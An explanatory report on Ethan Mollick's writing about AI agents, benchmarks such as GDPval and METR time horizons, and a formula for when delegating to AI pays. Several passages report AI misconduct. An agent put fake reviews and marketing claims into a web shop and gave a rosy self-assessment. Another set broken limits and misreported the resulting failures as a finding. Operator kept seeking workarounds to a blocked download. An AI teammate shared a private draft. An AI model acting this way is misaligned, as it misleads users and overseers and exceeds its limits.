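# Ethan Mollick on AI agents and AI doing real economic work

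## What Mollick means by co-intelligence and by an agent

Ethan Mollick is an associate professor of management at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania. According to his Wharton faculty page, he studies how artificial intelligence affects work, entrepreneurship and education, and co-directs the school's Generative AI Labs. He writes the newsletter *One Useful Thing* and has published two books about working with AI, *Co-Intelligence* (2024) and *Co-Existence* (October 2026).

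Mollick changed his mind about how people work with AI between the two books. The first taught readers to work alongside a chatbot such as ChatGPT, one small step at a time. In October 2024 he tried an AI system that could operate a computer on its own, and since then he has argued that people are moving from step-by-step work to delegation, in which a person assigns a whole task to an AI agent and judges the result. Much of his evidence comes from his own trials, which he described in the newsletter, often within days of a product's release. He is a skilled user who sometimes had early access from the companies, and his trials are mostly single attempts.

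### Co-intelligence

Mollick uses "co-intelligence" to mean work that a person and a chatbot do together in many small steps. The person asks for something, checks the answer, adds knowledge that the chatbot lacks, and asks for the next piece. His 2024 book gives four rules for this, which he went through in an interview with Stanford Seed (2024), an institute at Stanford's business school. The rules are to try AI on everything, to be "the human in the loop", to treat the AI like a person and tell it what kind of person to be, and to assume that today's AI is the worst you will ever use.

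Two arguments support the second rule. In *Learning to Live With AI*, a review of the book, Rose argues that AI systems need human judgment and are liable to go wrong without it. Mollick told Stanford Seed that AI in 2024 did better than many people at parts of their jobs, but that each person almost certainly still did better than the AI at whatever they did best. The fourth rule implies that this second argument will eventually stop holding as AI improves.

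Mollick (2024), in *I, Cyborg*, describes two styles of co-intelligence and illustrates both with examples from writing the first book. A "centaur" clearly divides the work between human and machine. For example, Mollick would choose the statistical methods for an analysis and let the AI draw the graphs. A "cyborg" blends human and machine work within a single task. When Mollick got stuck on a paragraph, he asked for ten versions of it in four styles, and the options helped him find a way forward, though he used almost none of the text. He also set up a pompous AI reader named Ozymandias to tell him what to simplify, and followed its advice on cuts but not on jokes.

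In centaur work, the person splits up the job and passes single pieces to the AI. Delegating to an agent also involves handing work over, but the AI plans how to split up the job too.

Both styles depend on knowing which pieces to hand over, which is hard because AI can do some difficult tasks but not some easy ones. Dell'Acqua, McFowland, Mollick and colleagues named this uneven boundary of AI ability the jagged frontier in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023). They randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with OpenAI's GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting. On 18 realistic tasks inside the frontier, consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster, and produced results of more than 40% higher quality. On a task chosen because it lay outside the frontier, consultants with AI were 19 percentage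 points less likely to reach the correct answer than those without.

That last figure supports Mollick's warning that AI needs watching, but it complicates his rule about keeping a human in the loop. The consultants who went wrong were trained professionals who saw the AI's answer and could have rejected it, yet they did worse than colleagues without AI. Having a human in the loop helps only if that person can tell when a task is beyond the AI's abilities. In a passage from the book quoted on the technical-writing blog I'd Rather Be Writing, Mollick recommends learning the shape of the frontier by experiment.

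The shape also changes. In a 2026 podcast interview, Sana's *Ethan Mollick*, he said AI was weak at both counting the letters in "strawberry" and solving olympiad mathematics until the arrival of reasoning models, which write out intermediate working before they answer. He said AI was still terrible at long fiction. He also thinks each job has a "micro frontier" that only people who know the job well can map, since nobody at an AI company is testing what a model can do for a supply chain manager at a German carmaker.

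### Chatbots, agents and harnesses

A chatbot answers a message and waits, leaving any action to the person. In *The End of Search, The Beginning of Research*, from early 2025, Mollick noted that experts disagree about what an agent is and loosely defined one as an AI that is given a goal and can pursue it autonomously. That autumn, in *Real AI Agents and Real Work*, he added planning and the use of tools such as web search and code to the definition. He had earlier used the term more broadly in *I, Cyborg*, where he described GPTs, the customised chatbots that users can set up inside ChatGPT, as an early form of agent. The later definition would exclude most of them.

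A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools and an environment to act in. In *The twilight of the chatbots* (June 2026), Mollick treats the harness as part of what separates agents from chatbots, and names Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex as apps made for agents. A model in a chat window produces text for a person to use, but the same kind of model in a harness can open files, run programs, look at the results and continue working. A better harness can therefore make an agent more capable without any change to the model.

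In his February 2026 buying guide, excerpted in beSpacific's *A Guide to Which AI to Use in the Agentic Era*, Mollick told readers to consider models, apps and harnesses separately. Until a few months earlier, "using AI" had meant talking to a chatbot. The programmer Willison (2026) compared successive editions and noticed that the guide was all about chat in mid-2025 and mostly about agentic systems a year later.

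Mollick still converses with agents, and several of the systems below began by asking him questions, but he no longer chooses each next step.

### The trials, from October 2024 to January 2026

The first agent that impressed Mollick was a version of Anthropic's Claude that could use a computer. It received screenshots of a remote desktop and sent back mouse movements and typing. In *When you give a Claude a mouse*, he recounts asking it for a high school lesson plan on *The Great Gatsby*, with the book in readable chunks, assignments, and links to the Common Core (American school standards) in one spreadsheet. Claude downloaded the book, searched the web for existing lesson plans, filled in a first version, looked up the standards and revised the spreadsheet. Mollick walked away while it worked. When he checked the result, he saw no obvious errors, though he acknowledged there might be some.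 He would have had to direct a chatbot through each of those stages, but he wrote that using the agent felt like "delegating a task rather than managing one".

His second test was *Paperclip Clicker*, a browser game about making and selling paperclips that starts with a single button and grows more complicated. Mollick gave Claude the game's address and told it to win. Claude planned dozens of moves ahead and revised a wrong guess about when new features would appear. It also ran a sensible experiment on prices, but misread the result and maximised demand instead of revenue. Mollick interrupted and told it to raise the price. Claude did so, then repeated the faulty calculation and went back to its own answer. He needed several more tries to correct the error. By the time the remote desktop crashed, Claude had made over 100 moves without asking him anything.

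After a restart, Mollick hinted that Claude might use its abilities as a computer, and Claude wrote code to automate the game. The code did not quite work, so Claude went back to clicking and this time avoided the pricing mistake. Then the desktop crashed again. Claude tried several repairs and finally declared victory. The Decoder's *AI researcher tests Claude's ability to play humanity-destroying game with mixed results* identifies the model as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and quotes its justification that it had reached "a significant milestone" within its technical constraints.

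Mollick's conclusion was mixed. The system was persistent and recovered from most errors, but one bad inference wasted a lot of time, and its shopping and stock research was shallow. He also found it hard to use as a co-intelligence because it was difficult to steer and did not check in regularly. He therefore had few chances to add what he knew, whereas a chatbot gives the user a chance after every answer.

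By early 2025 OpenAI had released two agents within about two weeks, and Mollick compared them. One of them, Operator, was a general-purpose agent that worked through a web browser. He asked it to read his latest post, go to Google's image generator, make a suitable picture and download it. Operator found the post and made the picture, but OpenAI's restrictions blocked the download. It then tried one workaround after another (the clipboard, direct links, the site's source code) without success. Mollick attributed some of these failures to the restrictions and the rest to the agent's confusion about the task.

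Deep Research did one kind of job, which was to search for sources, read them and write a report. Mollick asked it a disputed question from his own field, when startups should stop exploring and begin to scale. After some clarifying questions and five minutes of work, it returned 13 pages with six citations, all to sources he considered high-quality. He saw no errors, wanted a few more sources, and said he would have been satisfied with this draft from a beginning PhD student. He concluded that narrow agents could already do valuable work but that general-purpose agents were not ready. Platformer's *ChatGPT's deep research might be the first good agent*, an independent trial from the same week, likewise found that Operator struggled with basic tasks.

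That division did not last long. In *Claude Code and What Comes Next*, Mollick described how, in January 2026, he asked Claude Code, a general-purpose agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.5 model, to invent and build an online business that would earn him $1,000 a month with no work on his part. The agent asked three multiple-choice questions and decided to sell sets of 500 prompts to professionals for $39. It then worked alone for 74 minutes, wrote hundreds of files, and gave him one file to run, which put a working shop on the web.

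The shop included fake marketing claims and fake reviews. The 2024 system had mostly failed by visibly going round in circles, whereas Claude Code finished the job but left these faults in the product. When Mollick had the agent test the site as various customers, its first report was rosy, and it flagged the reviews only after he asked for a more critical one. The trial also didn't show that the business would make money. Mollick suspected that it would, but he had removed the payment link, so nobody could buy anything.

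Mollick credited the leap to models that corrected many of their own errors, especially in programming, and to a better harness. The harness helped the model handle long tasks, which fill its context window (the text it can take in at one time) with documents, images and conversation. When the window filled up, Claude Code wrote notes on its progress, cleared the window, and started again from the notes. It loaded written instructions for particular jobs, such as building a spreadsheet, only when it needed them ("Skills"), and it passed pieces of work to subagents, which are further AI instances with their own context windows. Because all this ran on his own computer, Mollick warned readers to make backups and to keep the agent away from anything they could not risk losing.

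Mollick reports in *What it feels like to work with Mythos* that by June 2026 a newer Claude model had worked alone for nine and a half hours on a piece of research software. The mistakes agents made in 2024 and early 2025 are a poor guide to what agents can do now, but they still show which kinds of error an agent has to recover from.

### Why long chains of steps began to work

In *Real AI Agents and Real Work*, Mollick says that most of the assumptions behind the old argument against agents turned out to be wrong. The argument was that agents would fail at long tasks because any step can go wrong and one failure ruins the whole task. He relies on *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) to explain why these assumptions were wrong.

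Their starting point is a simple model. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, that errors are independent of one another, and that the agent never repairs one. The chance of *n* correct steps in a row is then *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *pⁿ*. Setting this equal to a required success rate *s* and solving for *n* gives the longest task the agent can finish at that rate:

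*n* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

*s* is 0.5 for an even chance of success. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, also uses a 50% chance in its time horizon, but it measures tasks by the hours they take skilled humans instead of by steps. The table includes a stricter standard of 90% as well.

| Accuracy per step | Steps at an even chance of success | Steps at a 90% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
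| 90% | about 7 | about 1 |
| 99% | about 69 | about 10 |
| 99.9% | about 693 | about 105 |
| 99.99% | about 6,931 | about 1,054 |

When *p* is close to 1, the number of steps an agent has an even chance of finishing is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so cutting errors by a factor of ten makes the feasible task ten times longer. Small gains in accuracy therefore produce large gains in what agents can do, though the move from 99% to 99.9% would look negligible on a test of single questions. The right-hand column shows that if a client will tolerate only one failure in ten, an agent with an even chance of finishing 693 steps is reliable enough for tasks of only about 105 steps.

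One error need not ruin a task if the agent can correct it. If an agent catches and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes, 99% accuracy per step has the same effect as 99.9%, and the task length at which it has an even chance of success rises from 69 steps to 693. Programming suits self-correction well because a crash exposes the mistake, whereas an agent misled by a fake review on a website gets no such signal.

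Sinha and colleagues themselves show that the independence assumption is the weaker part of the model. They gave language models a list of common five-letter words, each with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step. Yet even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B answering without intermediate reasoning, fell below 50% accuracy on the whole task within 15 turns. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, it would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69.

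To find out why accuracy fell as the task went on, the researchers replaced a model's earlier answers with a set containing a chosen share of wrong ones, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the more new errors the model made. They call this effect self-conditioning, and it occurred in larger models too. It did not occur in models trained to reason before answering, whose accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers also measured how many additions a model could do within a single turn at 80% accuracy or better. GPT-5, the strongest reasoning model they tested, did 2,176, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet.

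Mollick overstates this result when he says that the biggest and latest thinking models are "actually self-correcting". The reasoning models in the tampering experiment ignored earlier mistakes rather than fixing them. A model that adds the next number correctly to a wrong total gets credit for that turn, even though the total stays wrong. Sinha and colleagues state that their measure of success on the whole task does not account for self-correction. Evidence that agents repair their work has to come from elsewhere, and Mollick's Claude Code trials provide some.

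Real tasks also violate the model's assumptions in other ways. Their steps differ in difficulty, which is another instance of the jagged frontier. An agent with 99 steps at 99.9% accuracy and one step at 50% finishes about 45% of the time, and improving the 99 easy steps hardly helps. Operator's trouble with the download was a similar case. Errors can also share a cause. Mollick corrected the pricing mistake in *Paperclip Clicker*, but it came back because the same bad reasoning produced the price and then evaluated it. Self-checking fixes such errors much less often than its average success rate suggests. Sinha and colleagues accordingly describe progress on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. The paper explains why agents could improve so abruptly, but not how reliable they are in any particular job.

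### The end of co-intelligence

Mollick announced his second book on 4 June 2026 in a post titled *Co-Existence and the End of Co-Intelligence*. He says in the post that his first book described a world of chatbots, with people at the centre and AI as their helper, but that AI companies never meant to stop there. He says they were aiming for self-directed agents, which felt distant until the first real coding agents appeared in late 2025. He told Sana that the back-and-forth of co-intelligence made sense while AI made many mistakes, needed close watching and could not act in the world, but that errors have since become rarer, though not absent, and models can now work alone for hours.

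Mollick thinks co-intelligence has ended as the normal way to get valuable work out of AI, but "end" is a strong word for what he describes. Later the same month, in *The twilight of the chatbots*, he called the older approach "still common and useful" and said only that valuable work was increasingly done in other ways. In the Sana interview, he still saw a need for people in the loop.

By his account, Mollick did much of the work on *Co-Existence* himself. He wrote every chapter draft, then got comments from both human and AI readers. Several models checked his facts, though he also read every cited work, and he turned to AI when he got stuck. This is cyborg and centaur work of the kind he described in 2024. He delegated the book's website to Claude Code, which built it from a few instructions, the text and the cover. Even with some changes from him, the site took minutes, while its predecessor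 had taken hours. He delegated even more of the work on a page addressed to AI systems that might recommend the book to their users. Codex showed drafts to dozens of models, compared versions, and delivered the final text.

Mollick gives two reasons for doing the writing himself. First, AI writes long prose badly, with recognisable tics and little sense of story, though a better model could remove this reason. Second, readers of a book under his name expect his own views in his own voice, and he wanted to meet that expectation. This reason holds however well AI writes. He thought that even his limited use of AI may have led him to resolve some intellectual struggles too quickly, and may have redirected his thinking without his noticing.

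## What counts as real economic work

In most of the trials described so far, Mollick himself judged the agent's work. In September 2025 he claimed more broadly that AIs could now do "real, economically relevant work". His main evidence was a new OpenAI test in which professionals judged the results. The claim is easiest to defend for single tasks, harder for whole jobs, and hardest for organisations, where finishing more tasks may not produce more of anything people want.

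### GDPval

OpenAI built *GDPval* from the nine sectors that each contribute over 5% of US GDP (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). It picked the occupations in each sector with the highest total pay, leaving out those that people do mostly away from a computer, for a total of 44. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and the expert's finished product, such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck. The median task takes an expert about four hours, but a few take weeks, which raises the average to seven hours or more.

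For 220 of the tasks, other experts from the same occupation read the request and ranked two or more unlabelled products. Each comparison took over an hour. The AI wins if the grader prefers its work and ties if the grader rates the two as equally good. The grading wasn't perfectly blind, because Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Graders also agreed with one another only 71% of the time.

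In the first results, the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, which won or tied 47.6% of comparisons. Mollick wrote that the human experts had won, "but barely", and correctly expected the next generation of models to beat them. *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) gives a win-or-tie rate of 70.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released that December, and Mollick has cited 72%. Counting ties with wins slightly overstates the AI's performance. At a combined rate of 50%, graders prefer the human's work half the time and the AI's less than half. At 72%, they prefer the human's work only 28% of the time, so the AI is ahead as long as fewer than 44% of comparisons are ties.

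Later scores are harder to compare. In June 2026 Mollick wrote in One Useful Thing that GDPval and two measures of task length were all rising faster than exponentially, but a win rate cannot do so for long because it cannot exceed 100%. More recent results come from Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models and has adapted OpenAI's tasks into a benchmark that ranks models against each other on the Elo scale used in chess. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, despite a higher score on the company's overall index. Under the standard Elo formula, Astra would win about 44% of direct comparisons with Sol. Its lower score may be partly due to its taking far fewer steps per task (24 against 45).

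Mollick found the reasons for the early losses encouraging. Claude, Gemini and Grok most often lost because they failed to follow instructions, and GPT-5 because of formatting. He expected both faults to fade quickly. Prompting GPT-5 to check its files carefully raised its win rate by 5 percentage points. But other experts who rated GPT-5's losing work called about 29% of it bad or catastrophic. About 3% was catastrophic, a category that covers things like a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. A win rate counts these the same as any other loss. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their savings estimates leave out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. They also did not rate the losing human work in the same way, so GDPval doesn't show whether the AI made such mistakes more often than the experts did.

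GDPval also gives the AI a task that somebody has already found and explained, whereas in an office, working out what to do can be a large part of the job. Patwardhan and colleagues tested this by cutting the prompts to 42% of their length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, and GPT-5 did worse. They also excluded tasks that need extensive tacit knowledge, proprietary software or communication with other people. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026), Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, who run a rival benchmark, say they think it is a mistake to choose fields by their share of GDP, because AI's impact is so uneven across the economy. That matters for tracking the most advanced models, but Mollick's claim was about economic relevance, for which GDP is a sensible starting point.

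Epoch AI, a research group, describes GDPval's tasks as well specified. Epoch's own test includes some of the context that GDPval's tasks lack. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and marked the results as they would mark an employee's. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, which Epoch counts as failing. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the length of the tested models' output so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then reported those failures as a key finding about the models. But the researchers dropped one task, making basic charts, because AI could now usually do it in one try. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found in November that these newer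 models did not meet the employee standard either.

These results are compatible with the GDPval scores, because a report can be judged better than an expert's and still need an hour of corrections. GDPval graders compare the AI's work with one expert's, while Epoch asks whether an employer could use it without changes.

### Reproducing a published paper

Mollick's own example of valuable work came from academic research. He gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an economics paper that reported several experiments, along with its data archive, and asked it to replicate the findings. Claude sorted through the files, translated the statistical code from Stata into Python, worked through the findings and reported success. Mollick spot-checked the results and had a second model, GPT-5 Pro, repeat the replication. He found no problems. Several other papers went similarly well, though some archives were too large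 or had faulty data.

This kind of work is unusually easy to check because the published paper contains the numbers the code should produce. But Claude could see those numbers too, so its success is weaker evidence than if it had worked without them. A harder trial would use papers with known errors and count how many the agent caught. Mollick noted that researchers would need to benchmark the method for accuracy before relying on it.

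He presented the trial as a partial answer to the replication crisis, in which researchers have failed to confirm many important findings. Reproducing an analysis means running it again on the same data, whereas replicating a study usually means collecting new data. Mollick's prompts used "replicate", but he explained in a footnote that Claude had worked with existing data and had also applied some new statistical approaches to it. Such a check can expose a coding mistake or a result that depends on one choice of method, but a psychologist would need new participants to find out whether a result arose by chance in one sample. The trial supports his claim about tasks, since checking analyses is skilled work that takes people many hours, but it doesn't address much of the replication crisis.

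### Time horizons

Mollick (2026) reported in *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* that METR's time horizon, the task length at which AI has a 50% chance of success, doubled eight times, from four minutes in 2024 to 17 hours in April 2026, before the benchmark "ran out". METR had too few long tasks left. According to The Decoder, only five of METR's 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more, and METR's estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos had a confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours.

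METR then wrote harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that public models reached up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. In October, Mollick had written that other studies pointed to a much higher number, 17 weeks or more. Seventeen weeks was also the top of a range he had given in June, when he described how Claude Opus 4.7 had taken 14 hours to build a software package that would have taken people between 2 and 17 weeks. Finishing one package doesn't show that the model would succeed half the time on other projects of that length.

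In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean an AI can do a job. The hours refer to how long a task takes someone new to the work, such as a recent hire or an outside contractor, and an employee who knows the context would often be faster. The tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity. Most jobs also involve dealing with other people and have goals that no program can score.

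### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Mollick made a similar argument in 2025 when he asked whether AI was ready to replace human jobs. He answered "No (at least not soon)", because GDPval measures tasks and a job consists of many tasks. As a professor he teaches, does research, supports students and fills in annual reports. If AI does some of this work, his job shifts towards the rest. He said the argument holds only if AI remains jagged and cannot substitute for all the complex work of human interaction.

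In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) wrote that AI was still jagged in autumn 2026, but that the remaining gaps were now in taste and judgment rather than simple errors. He called Anthropic's newest model, Fable 5.2, "almost" an artificial general intelligence, which he defined as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He noted that this definition excludes dealing with people and most actual jobs. To illustrate the gaps, he described asking Fable to turn a famously punishing literature course, taught by the poet W. H. Auden in 1941, into something fun. Its first website was accurate but joyless, and its next attempt was a childish game about ringing bells. Fable fixed each problem within minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but had not caught any of them itself.

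The condition about human interaction also held, at least for work in groups. In *The Organizational AI Gap*, Mollick (2026) wrote that models understand individuals quite well but miss the unwritten rules of groups, such as who gets to decide. He described a study in which Google researchers placed an AI teammate on more than 20 real teams for five months. The agent did a lot of useful work, but it also shared an unfinished poster that its owner had not wanted anyone to see, and took minor problems to senior people. When an engineering lead told it in a team channel to stop talking, it sent the lead a private message asking to take such feedback "offline". A job that depends on handling colleagues well is therefore safer than one that mostly produces documents.

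Even if both conditions hold, they protect jobs less than they seem to. Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn $20,000 a year and take at most 20 minutes of his time a month. It screened 22 ideas, read public agendas from 201 local governments, and designed a service that would tell equipment sellers about park and water projects before they went out to bid. Such a plan would have impressed him if it had come from a team of MBA students. He doubted that the AI could run the business alone, but suspected that a few hours of human work a week would fill the gap. That is much less than a full-time job. If agents took over four-fifths of each of five employees' work, one employee could do what was left, even though nobody's job had been fully automated. Whether the other four kept their jobs would depend on how much more of the work customers wanted.

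Tasks may also move from one profession to another. In June Mollick cited a study of Claude Code in which people from other professions succeeded at coding tasks about as often as software engineers did.

So far, employers seem to have adjusted mainly by hiring less. Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, followed Danish firms that first used AI in 2023. By late 2025, employment at these firms had fallen 11% further below its earlier path than employment at firms that had not adopted AI. The whole gap came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time staff, which hired fewer people but did not lay off more. The effect was too small to show in national employment. Because these firms adopted AI in the chatbot era, the result is weak evidence about agents in particular. Interviews at 58 companies for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) also found few layoffs but reduced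 hiring, though all 58 companies used Claude.

### More output, more value

Mollick also showed that completed tasks can be worthless. He gave Claude a corporate memo and asked for a PowerPoint, then kept asking for versions from different perspectives until he had 17. Each deck could count as a success on a benchmark, but in a company 16 of them would only waste people's time. He worried that people would use agents to do more of their current tasks without asking why anyone did them.

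The same problem appears in software on a much larger scale. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The tools included autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. The table shows the combined effect of adopting all three, from writing code to releasing it.

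| What the developers produced | Output after adoption, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (packaged versions) | 1.3 times |

Commits therefore rose by 180% but releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the steps that still need people, such as reviewing code. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and the human effort that follows it, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified version of their model shows how strong this effect is. Suppose that a stage combines AI-written code *X* and human effort *H*, with equal weight on each:

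*Y* = (½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent of −3 follows from the elasticity of 0.25. If *X* and *H* both start at 1, so does the output *Y*. Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by about 21%, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. The equal weights are illustrative, not estimated in the study, but with any weights, a fixed amount of human effort limits how much output can rise.

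People also did not use more software as a result. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but their total use in the first three months after launch did not. Either many of the extra apps were poor or people had not found them yet, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, which could account for much of the benefit. Chen and Stratton (2026) do look inside companies in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, and they also find that productivity gains from coding agents only partly reach final output. Across 718 firms, code reviews took longer after firms adopted agents, and reviewers sent more of the code back for changes.

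In *The Organizational AI Gap*, Mollick describes a similar pattern in companies that have adopted AI aggressively. Executives told him that a few teams of two or three people had become ten to a hundred times more productive than a year earlier, finishing projects that had occupied dozens of people for months. Their companies had seen no such boom, only infighting and trouble coordinating the work. These are impressions from conversations, not measurements, and finishing projects faster may not increase a company's earnings proportionally.

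Mollick says this is because AI is still a "single-player" technology, in which one person works with one AI or directs many agents. If 10,000 people at a company each have a powerful AI, the company has 10,000 private accounts and no advantage as an organisation. He and Lilach Mollick, his wife and collaborator, sort the alternatives by whether AI joins the work as a participant or serves as shared infrastructure, and by whether the company keeps its existing structure. Their team tried Claude Tag, which adds Claude to Slack channels as a participant. Claude took orders from everyone and generated a lot of material, and the results were confusing.

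The coding studies suggest that shared AI would not be enough. Output shrinks wherever a person has to approve something, and those approvals would still be needed if everyone used the same system. The need for approval may also help explain the tiny teams, since two or three people can approve most of their own work. Mollick says that these teams intrude on the work of legal, marketing, engineering and sales. Some of the checks they skip are probably useless, but others prevent expensive mistakes, so part of the measured speed may create problems for other departments later.

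Anthropic's interviewees said that the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around it, which supports Mollick's emphasis on structure. But part of the gap may exist simply because many workers don't use AI for tasks where others do. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) uses a nationally representative US survey and finds that workers use generative AI across many occupations and tasks, though in most of those tasks fewer than half of workers use it.

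## When delegating to an agent pays

Companies gain less from AI than their fastest teams do, partly because people have to check what it produces. Anyone who hands a single task to an agent has to check the result too. In January 2026 Mollick proposed a rule for deciding when delegating is worth that effort, which he called the Equation of Agentic Work. He presented it in One Useful Thing's *Management as AI superpower*, where he also made the broader claim that people who already know how to manage do best with agents. He withdrew part of that claim in October.

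### The Equation of Agentic Work

The rule uses three quantities: how long the task would take the person (*H*), how likely the AI is to produce acceptable output on a given attempt (*p*), and how long the person spends asking for the work, waiting for it and checking it (*A*). Mollick gives the rule in words, and this report adds the symbols.

Suppose the person tries the AI once and does the task alone if the output isn't good enough. They always spend *A*, and with probability 1 − *p* they also spend *H*, so the average time is *A* + (1 − *p*)*H*. Without the AI they would have spent *H*. The average saving is therefore:

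*H* − [*A* + (1 − *p*)*H*] = *pH* − *A*

Delegation saves time when *p* is greater than *A*/*H*. One of Mollick's examples is a one-hour task whose result takes 30 minutes to check. The AI has to succeed more than half the time to break even, and at 90% it saves only 24 minutes, before counting the time to write the prompt. He contrasts this with a ten-hour task, which could justify several hours of work with the AI. If that work takes three hours, a 30% chance of success is enough to break even.

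Mollick then applies the rule to GDPval, OpenAI's comparison of AI and expert work. He takes a seven-hour task, a 72% chance of success and an hour of checking, and reports an average saving of 3 hours. The formula gives 0.72 × 7 − 1, or about 4 hours. His answer would require *A* to be about 2 hours. He says that prompts take time to write, but an extra hour is a long time to spend on them.

The GDPval paper (Patwardhan et al.) suggests a better explanation for Mollick's 3 hours. It gives an average of 404 minutes for an expert to do a task and 109 minutes to review the AI's version, and 0.72 × 404 − 109 is about 182 minutes. He probably used these figures and loosely described the review time as an hour.

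It's unclear whether 109 minutes is too high or too low for ordinary use. The graders had at least two products to read, so someone checking only one might be faster. But the graders only had to decide which was better, and someone sending the work to a client has to be more careful. Patwardhan and colleagues also left out the time spent reviewing human work, which many employers would review anyway.

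### What "forty percent faster" means

In September 2025 Mollick had described a workflow based on the same paper. An expert delegates a task and reviews the result. If it isn't good enough, the expert tries a couple more times with corrections or better instructions, then does the task alone if those attempts fail. Mollick wrote that experts who worked this way would finish "forty percent faster and sixty percent cheaper". These numbers match the ratios of 1.39 for speed and 1.63 for cost that Patwardhan and colleagues estimated for GPT-5.

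A speed ratio of 1.39 means that the work takes 1/1.39 of the original time, or 72%, so the expert saves 28%. "Forty percent faster" is a fair description of this, just as a car doing 70 is 40% faster than one doing 50. A cost ratio of 1.63 means that a $100 job now costs $61. Calling that "sixty percent cheaper" is misleading, because most readers would think the job now costs $40.

The ratios are also based on the expert retrying until the AI succeeds, however many tries that takes. The table compares this with trying once. Its percentages are calculated from the paper's speed ratios.

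| Model | Success rate | Try once, then do it yourself | Retry without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 15% more time | 117% more time |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 2% less time | 6% less time |
| o3 | 35.2% | 7% less time | 22% less time |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 11% less time | 28% less time |

Mollick's rule predicts which models save time. If an expert takes 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt, the break-even success rate is 27%. GPT-4o's success rate was well below this, so using it wasted the expert's time. o4-mini's was just above it, so using it saved almost no time.

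The workflow Mollick described, which stops after two or three attempts, would have saved about 18% to 22% of the expert's time with GPT-5. The same calculation gives much larger savings for later models. With the 72% figure he used for GPT-5.2, a single attempt saves about 45%.

### Where the rule can mislead

The rule depends on *p*, which the jagged frontier makes hard to estimate. Someone who delegates the same kind of task every week can count successes, but someone delegating a new kind has to guess. An average can also hide two very different groups of tasks. Suppose an AI succeeds 90% of the time on four-fifths of tasks and never on the rest, for an average of 72%. With *H* at 7 hours and *A* at 2, break-even is 29%, so a first attempt is worthwhile. But if it fails, there is a 71% chance that the task is one the AI can't do. A second attempt then has only a 26% chance of success,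 which is below break-even, so the person should stop.

Patwardhan and colleagues expect retries to go better than their estimates imply, because the expert can correct the prompt and gets faster at reviewing. That is plausible when the AI missed an instruction, but a clearer prompt won't give the AI an ability it lacks.

Averages cause another problem because the AI's win rate in GDPval falls steadily as tasks get longer. Two invented tasks, one of 2 hours with a 90% chance of success and one of 12 hours with a 54% chance, average 7 hours and 72%, like Mollick's example. Multiplying those averages gives 5.0 hours, but the average of *pH* is 4.1 hours. Delegating a long task can be worthwhile at a higher failure rate, but the AI also fails at long tasks more often.

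Mollick's value for *p* also counts output as acceptable only if it beats or ties with an expert's, which is too strict for some users. When other experts re-rated the work on which GPT-5 had lost, they judged it better than the human's 23% of the time and acceptable but weaker about half the time. A user who would accept anything usable would therefore have a *p* of about 82% rather than 39%, and the average saving from one attempt would rise from 44 minutes to more than three and a half hours.

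The bar is too low for other users. Epoch AI graded AI work as it would an employee's, and even the best models of autumn 2026 fell short. The same output can have a high or low *p* depending on who uses it, so each user has to estimate *p* against their own standard.

The most serious gap in the rule is that it treats every failure as one the checker catches. Suppose that 30% of failures slip through and that each takes 40 hours to repair later. If *s* is the share that slips through and *R* is the repair time, the saving becomes:

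*pH* − *A* − (1 − *p*)*s*(*R* − *H*)

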